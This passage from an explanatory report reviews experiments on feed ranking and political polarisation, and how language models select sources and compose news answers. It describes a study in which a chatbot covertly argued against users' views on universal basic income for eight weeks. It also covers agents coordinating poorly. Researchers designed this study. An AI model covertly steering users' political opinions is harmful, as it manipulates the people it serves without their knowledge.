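Only two of the five rankings had a statistically significant individual effect. One moved constructive posts up and insulting or outraged ones down, and reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations. The other added news, up to 15% of the feed, and reduced it by 0.044. The remaining three had no clear effect. One moved constructive posts up without moving hostile ones down, one showed more posts that a language model expected both parties to value, and one showed more posts that contradicted stereotypes about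 the parties. But all five estimates were in the same direction, and the differences between them may be due to chance.

The ranking that added news is the closest to what maximising an exposure score would select, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the extra articles were also credible and matched to each user's interests. It also produced one of the largest declines in how people rated their experience of the platforms.

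These are small effects in a study with ten main outcomes, so on its own the result for polarisation is only moderately convincing. Many people also dropped out of the surveys, which drew 5,700 responses before the election and 3,739 before the inauguration from a sample of 9,386. The result is more credible because Levy found effects of a similar size by different methods, as did Piccardi and colleagues. The effect could be larger if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because people would also share different posts, but nobody has tested this.

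| Experiment | Change to the feed | Political opinions | Feelings between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Messages from opposing elites | Republicans 0.12 points more conservative | Not reported |
| Levy | Opposing instead of matching news outlets | No clear change | Gap 0.58 degrees smaller |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No clear change | No clear change |
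| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No clear change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | Not reported | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Not reported | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

### Is the change an improvement?

Some people value diverse exposure because it informs the public, whether or not it changes attitudes. A voter can read the best case against a carbon tax, understand it and still support the tax. On this view, the lack of effects on opinions is no objection to diverse exposure, and even the Republicans who became more conservative may have had good reasons. The right test is whether people understand more, which these experiments mostly did not measure.

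The little evidence on this point is mixed. In Bail and colleagues' experiment, about 62% of the people who followed the automated accounts could answer all the questions about the accounts' posts, so many did learn what the other side was saying. But Stray and colleagues found no improvement in knowledge of the news, even from the ranking that added news, and no increase in empathy for the other side. A news quiz does not test whether somebody can explain an opponent's argument, so this is only weak evidence against the view.

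Others want diverse exposure mainly because they expect it to reduce hostility. Its effects on hostility are small but may still be worth having. The American gap on the thermometer has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so a 1.5-degree reduction would undo about two and a half years of growth. A review that Stray and colleagues cite found an average effect of 5.4 degrees for other ways of reducing polarisation, but most of these were single sessions whose effects may not last, whereas a platform can keep a ranking running indefinitely.

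But less hostility is not always an improvement. Stray and colleagues say that disagreement and conflict are normal in a democracy, and that they aim to make conflict constructive. They also acknowledge research that finds little connection between affective polarisation and support for undemocratic behaviour. Their rankings had no clear effect on support for political violence. People who think diversity should unsettle established opinion could object to Piccardi and colleagues' choice of which posts to move down, since a movement may have good reasons to be angry or to reject bipartisan compromise. One of the researchers told Northeastern Global News that possible concerns about censorship led the team not to remove any posts, but moving a post far enough down the feed can have almost the same effect.

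People who doubt that filter bubbles matter would question whether a platform should give up any reach for diversity. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that what people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it shapes their views. Their results support this for adults with settled opinions during a presidential election, but are less informative about new users or less familiar issues, where people might be easier to influence.

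### Which score does the evidence favour?

None of these experiments tested an allocation chosen to maximise an exposure score, and none varied the distance between an article and its reader's view while keeping the tone and source the same. They therefore cannot show whether the range score, the squared-gap score or coverage of viewpoints is best. The reaction to opposing elites is a reason for caution about the range score, which rewards the largest distances most, but those messages differed from ordinary news in many other ways.

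The evidence does favour a score that takes account of what kind of article people see. One option that keeps the greedy guarantee is to give each article a quality between 0 and 1 and add up, for each user:

*f* = the sum, over viewpoints, of the highest quality among the articles she has seen from that viewpoint

A platform could base quality on the eight attitudes in the reranking experiment, for example by starting at 1 and subtracting one eighth for each attitude that an article expresses. A right-wing article that expresses six of them would then add 0.25 for a user who has seen nothing from the right. A right-wing article that expresses none would add 1, or 0.75 if she had already seen the first article. The score is monotone and submodular because the highest quality she has seen never falls as she sees more, and each article adds less if she has already seen a good one.

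This score doesn't account for harm, because adding even a very hostile article never lowers it. Giving hostile articles a negative value makes the score non-monotone and brings back the problems with harm that spreads through sharing. Removing the most hostile articles from the stock before allocation is simpler and keeps the guarantee for the rest.

Neither option would reproduce the main result of Piccardi and colleagues, who reduced hostility by moving posts already in people's feeds further down. The exposure model only adds articles, so a platform with that aim would also have to change how it ranks everything else.

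## Does the model apply when AI writes the content?

So far, people have written the articles and a platform has decided who sees them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do both. They can rank the posts in a feed, choose sources for a search answer, or write the answer. The exposure model fits ranking and choosing sources fairly well, because both involve picking from a finite list, but it fits writing poorly.

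### How many people get news from AI

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across its global survey used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. According to Press Gazette, the survey found no rise in Britain or the United States. But Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,166 American adults in August 2026, in which 15% said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. The two surveys asked about different frequencies, so their levels are not comparable.

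AI summaries in search results reach far more people. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reports that 77% of adults in the Pew survey came across them at least sometimes. Many are unrelated to news, and Google switches them off for some searches about breaking stories.

### Ranking posts and choosing sources

When a language model ranks a feed, the platform still has a list of posts and a limited number of slots. The main change is that the platform can estimate a post's value from its text as well as from past clicks. In experiments by Piccardi and colleagues, for example, a language model judged how hostile each post was.

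If the language model scores each post separately and the platform adds up the scores, the highest-scoring feed may be ten posts that all make the same point. To avoid this, the platform could have the language model label each post's viewpoint, then maximise coverage of viewpoints.

AI search has a similar problem. Many systems first retrieve documents and then write an answer from them, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. They can pass only a limited amount of text to the language model, so they have to choose a subset. Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, use the greedy rule for this:

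1. A language model splits the user's question into ten narrower ones.
2. A smaller model predicts which of these each of 100 candidate documents answers.
3. The greedy rule repeatedly picks the document that answers the most questions not yet covered, until it has ten documents.

The number of questions covered is monotone and submodular, and the only constraint is a cap on the number of documents. The rule therefore reaches at least 63% of the best possible predicted coverage.

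Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel tested this on 56 questions, using a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards new facts and discounts repeated ones. Choosing documents by relevance scored 0.625. Training the ranking model for coverage raised this to 0.656, and adding greedy selection raised it to 0.702. Greedy selection scored 0.887 when it was given the facts each document actually contained, so most of the remaining loss came from wrong predictions. The results are slightly inflated because the researchers tuned one setting on the test questions.

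Some systems limit the total length of the passages instead of their number, as in *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026). This *knapsack* constraint does not form a matroid. With a limit of 100 words, a system may choose one 100-word passage or two 50-word passages, but it cannot add either short passage to the long one. The ordinary greedy rule can then do badly, because it would choose a 100-word passage worth 2 over ten 10-word passages worth 1 each. Sviridenko showed in 2004 that a modified rule still guarantees 63%. It tries every starting set of three passages, then repeatedly adds the passage that adds the most value per word. Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel avoid the problem by cutting every document to 250 words.

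A selection rule can only include viewpoints that the search retrieved. *MULTI3IR* (2026) found that the top 20 documents that three retrieval models returned for open-ended questions mostly supported one dominant perspective. Searching separately with a description of each perspective recovered many of the missing documents. A system meant to show both sides of the carbon tax debate should therefore search for each side before selecting documents.

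### A quota for both sides

Quotas work for a language model's sources much as they do for feeds. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied 210 questions on 42 disputed topics. Their system gives the model the two highest-ranked documents in favour, the two highest-ranked against and one neutral document. These limits form a partition matroid, so picking the highest-ranked documents in each group is exactly optimal if the score is the sum of the documents' relevance.

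They tested the quota on collections to which they had added accurate but one-sided documents. Another language model labelled each answer as in favour (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1). The table shows the average label.

| How the system chose five documents | Extra documents in favour | Extra documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Highest relevance | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Highest relevance, plus an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.26 | −0.29 |
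| Relevance and low similarity to one another | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Quota | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Quota, plus the instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The instruction did little by itself, because it couldn't supply missing arguments. Choosing dissimilar documents helped, but documents can differ in wording and argument and still support the same side. The quota's advantage over this method was statistically clear only in the collection with extra documents on the "against" side.

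An average near zero does not show that each answer was balanced, since half could have been in favour and half against.

### Why good sources do not guarantee a good answer

Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel also checked how many of the facts in the chosen documents reached the answer. Documents chosen with perfect knowledge contained 89% of the relevant facts, and those chosen by their own method contained 80%. But answers written from the first set contained only 25% of the facts, compared with 27% for the second. The difference between the answers was not statistically clear, so it is safest to conclude only that better sources did not produce fuller answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by 2026 standards, wrote the answers and was limited to about twelve sentences. A stronger model might use its sources better.

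Revising the answer helped more than changing the sources. The researchers asked the language model which of its ten documents it had underused, then had it rewrite the answer from the same ten. After two rounds, the answer fully stated 42% of the most important facts, up from 34%.

In an answer of fixed length, adding a source can displace more useful material, so the answer's value may not be monotone in its sources. It may not be submodular either, because a rebuttal may be worth including only if the answer also contains the claim it rebuts.

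The range score cannot describe such an answer well. Suppose Ana, at −0.5, reads an answer that makes the best cases for and against a carbon tax. If the platform gives the whole text a leaning of 0, her range is 0.5. If it treats the two halves as articles at −1 and +1, her range is 2. It would still be 2 if the answer had nine sentences on one side and one dismissive sentence on the other. Order, wording and emphasis matter to the reader but don't affect this score.

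### The range of sources in AI answers

An AI answer usually cites fewer sources than a page of search results. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI search systems and to Google and Bing. The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 links per answer, while Google and Bing returned an average of 10.3 on the first page. Across all queries, though, the AI systems spread their links slightly more evenly over websites, and 37% of the websites in the study appeared only in AI results. So a single reader can see fewer sources even if users as a whole see a wider spread.

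For news, the range of sources cited looks narrower. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compared how often five AI systems cited news outlets with how much traffic those outlets received. Depending on the system, citations were more concentrated than traffic in 67% to 86% of countries. The systems also tended to favour the same outlets, more than the outlets' popularity would explain. However, the prompts were mostly in English, and citing only a few sources per answer may itself make citations more concentrated. Zhang and colleagues compared AI citations with search results across all kinds of website, so their results are compatible with these.

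*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) measured the political leaning of the news sources that models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity cited. The sources were overwhelmingly of high quality, but left-leaning outlets made up between 14.5% and 26.3% of them and right-leaning outlets at most 1.2%. This large imbalance among outlets doesn't show how balanced the answers were, because a report from a centrist outlet can describe both sides.

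Most people who get an AI answer don't open the sources it links to. Carragher and Carley cite an estimate that people click about one in twenty of these links. Counting the leanings of cited sources can therefore greatly overstate the variety of viewpoints a reader has seen.

### Do different people get the same answer?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. About 80% of responses compared time to a river, but the rest contained many different ideas. They also showed that answers to the same prompt often count as similar even when they express different ideas. Some excess similarity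 remained after they allowed for this.

The original study had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes them and finds that AI answers are more alike than human ones in all 13 languages it tested. On its similarity measure, pairs of answers from the same model averaged 0.857, and pairs from different models averaged 0.750. These results are good evidence that AI answers are unusually similar in general, but open-ended prompts are a poor guide to how similar AI answers about news are.

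The range score would not reflect this uniformity, because it adds up what each user sees without comparing users. If a million people read the same balanced answer, the score counts each of them in full, even if the answer leaves out the same argument for everyone.

Personalisation could have the opposite effect. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) trained two small models on feedback from users and then gave them the user's party. One model answered Democrats and Republicans differently on 19% to 24% of test questions, and the other on 3% to 4%. Each model had only one training run, so the result shows that such a split is possible but not how common it is.

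### Private answers and changing minds

The exposure model assumes that users pass articles along visible links. A chatbot's answer is private, and although Ana can copy it into a post, the company cannot trace its spread as a social network could. If nobody shares anything, reach and variety no longer conflict, because there are no followers to reach by choosing a milder article.

A conversation can also change the user's leaning, which the exposure model treats as fixed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured this with 3,160 people who used a specially built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly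 tried to change their minds.

The single conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of occasional hints, which moved them by 0.034. The conversation's effect was 0.49 points on the survey's five-point scale, or about 0.25 on a scale from −1 to +1, enough to move Ana from −0.5 to −0.25. The hints would move her by about 0.025.

Treating leanings as fixed is therefore a reasonable approximation for ordinary chatbot use, but a poor one during a conversation about the disputed issue itself. The researchers chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions, and measured the large effect immediately after the conversation. In a separate test about social media, an effect of 0.17 had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations can also have sizeable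 effects on behaviour, such as signing petitions.

The user also helps choose what comes next. In the Reuters Institute survey, 42% of those who used chatbots for news asked follow-up questions, which was the most common use. The answer to one question affects which question comes next, so the company cannot list all the possible placements in advance.

### Many assistants, no central allocator

In the exposure model, one platform makes all the placements, whereas AI assistants each serve one user and may come from competing companies. Dividing the decisions this way can cause a loss if the users are connected, but not if answers are private, every cap is per user and the total score is the sum of individual scores. The best allocation is then the best choice for each person, which separate assistants can find as well as a central allocator could.

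Coordination matters if the score also depends on variety across users. Suppose 100 assistants each choose one source from the same 100, and the score is the number of different sources that at least one person reads. If every assistant takes the source at the top of the same list, the score is 1, whereas a central allocator would score 100. The assistants could reach 100 by taking turns, if each one knew the earlier choices and picked the source that added most to the score. This is the rule from Goundan and Schulz that serves users in any order and keeps the guarantee of one half. It requires shared information and a shared goal, which competing assistants may lack.

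*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well AI agents coordinate when each serves a different user. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the optimum.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everybody | 64% | 32% |
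| One agent each, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, unable to communicate | 7% | 2% |

Adding a team lead improved the results. In groups of four or eight users, a lead told to rank jobs by value did better than the single agent.

This is only an analogy for news, because the agents were competing for a scarce budget, whereas one person reading an article does not stop another from reading it. The study is relevant to goals that depend on what users read between them, such as making sure that somebody reads each minority viewpoint. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) illustrates how similar agents can all make the same choice. After a warning that others might follow a routing tip, 50 GPT agents crowded onto one road, and their average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any one of them could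 have saved 69 minutes by switching roads.

### What AI can do that allocation cannot

An AI system can write a balanced account for each reader. Suppose Ana will read only one article about the carbon tax, and the platform has only articles at −1 and +1. The platform cannot show her both sides by allocating articles, but an AI system can cover both in one text, in her language and at a suitable level of detail. About a third of people who get news from chatbots told the Reuters Institute that they do so to combine stories from different outlets.

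There is some evidence that this works. Yang and colleagues also tested their full method, the quota plus the instruction, on a collection without the extra one-sided documents. A language model rated the answers without being told which method had produced each one, and its average rating for coverage of arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Ratings for accuracy and support from sources did not clearly change. Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also preferred the full method's answers. The answers were only three to five sentences long, and nobody tested whether they helped readers understand the debate better.

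The greater weakness is reach. A platform can put an article in the feed of somebody who would never look for it, but a chatbot mostly answers what people ask. In their experiment, Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to bring up basic income whenever it could do so naturally, and added news stories and conversation starters to create openings. Even so, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned it. Chatbot users are also more interested in news than most people, so a chatbot's balanced account may miss the readers who would gain most from it.

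Accuracy also matters, because an error in an AI-composed account can misrepresent every side. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew they at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate.

### A score for written answers

A workable score would have to measure the text that a person reads, including how well it presents each view. For each viewpoint *v*, let *q*ᵥ(*a*) be a number from 0 to 1 for how fully and fairly answer *a* presents it. For all the answers that one user has read, the score could be:

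*f* = the sum, over viewpoints, of the highest *q*ᵥ(*a*) among those answers

This resembles the quality score for articles, except that one text can now count towards several viewpoints. With two viewpoints, a balanced answer might score 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and a one-sided answer 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1. Two one-sided answers from opposite sides would score 2.0 together, but only if Ana reads both.

The score is monotone and submodular in the set of answers, so part of the theory applies again. A system could write 20 drafts for each question and show the one with the largest marginal gain. The drafts form a finite list, and the limit of one draft per question is a partition matroid constraint. If the questions and drafts do not depend on earlier choices, this method guarantees at least half of the best score that any choice of one draft per question could reach. Follow-up questions break that condition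 because they depend on earlier answers. If the drafts are too similar to offer much choice, the system could use several models or vary the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that varying the prompt reliably increases variety.

Measuring *q* is the hard part. People who hold a view could rate whether an answer states it fairly, and a language model could learn to predict their ratings. A stricter test would be to ask readers afterwards to explain each side's case. Factual accuracy needs a separate check, since a persuasive false argument could otherwise get a high *q*.

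Somebody must also decide which viewpoints count. One evaluation prompt in *WARP* (2026) favours answers that cover more distinct views, even if rare opinions get disproportionate space. That suits people who want minority voices to be visible, but it could make a fringe claim look like an equal side in an open debate. A system must also identify which questions are disputed, which *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) describes as a separate research problem.
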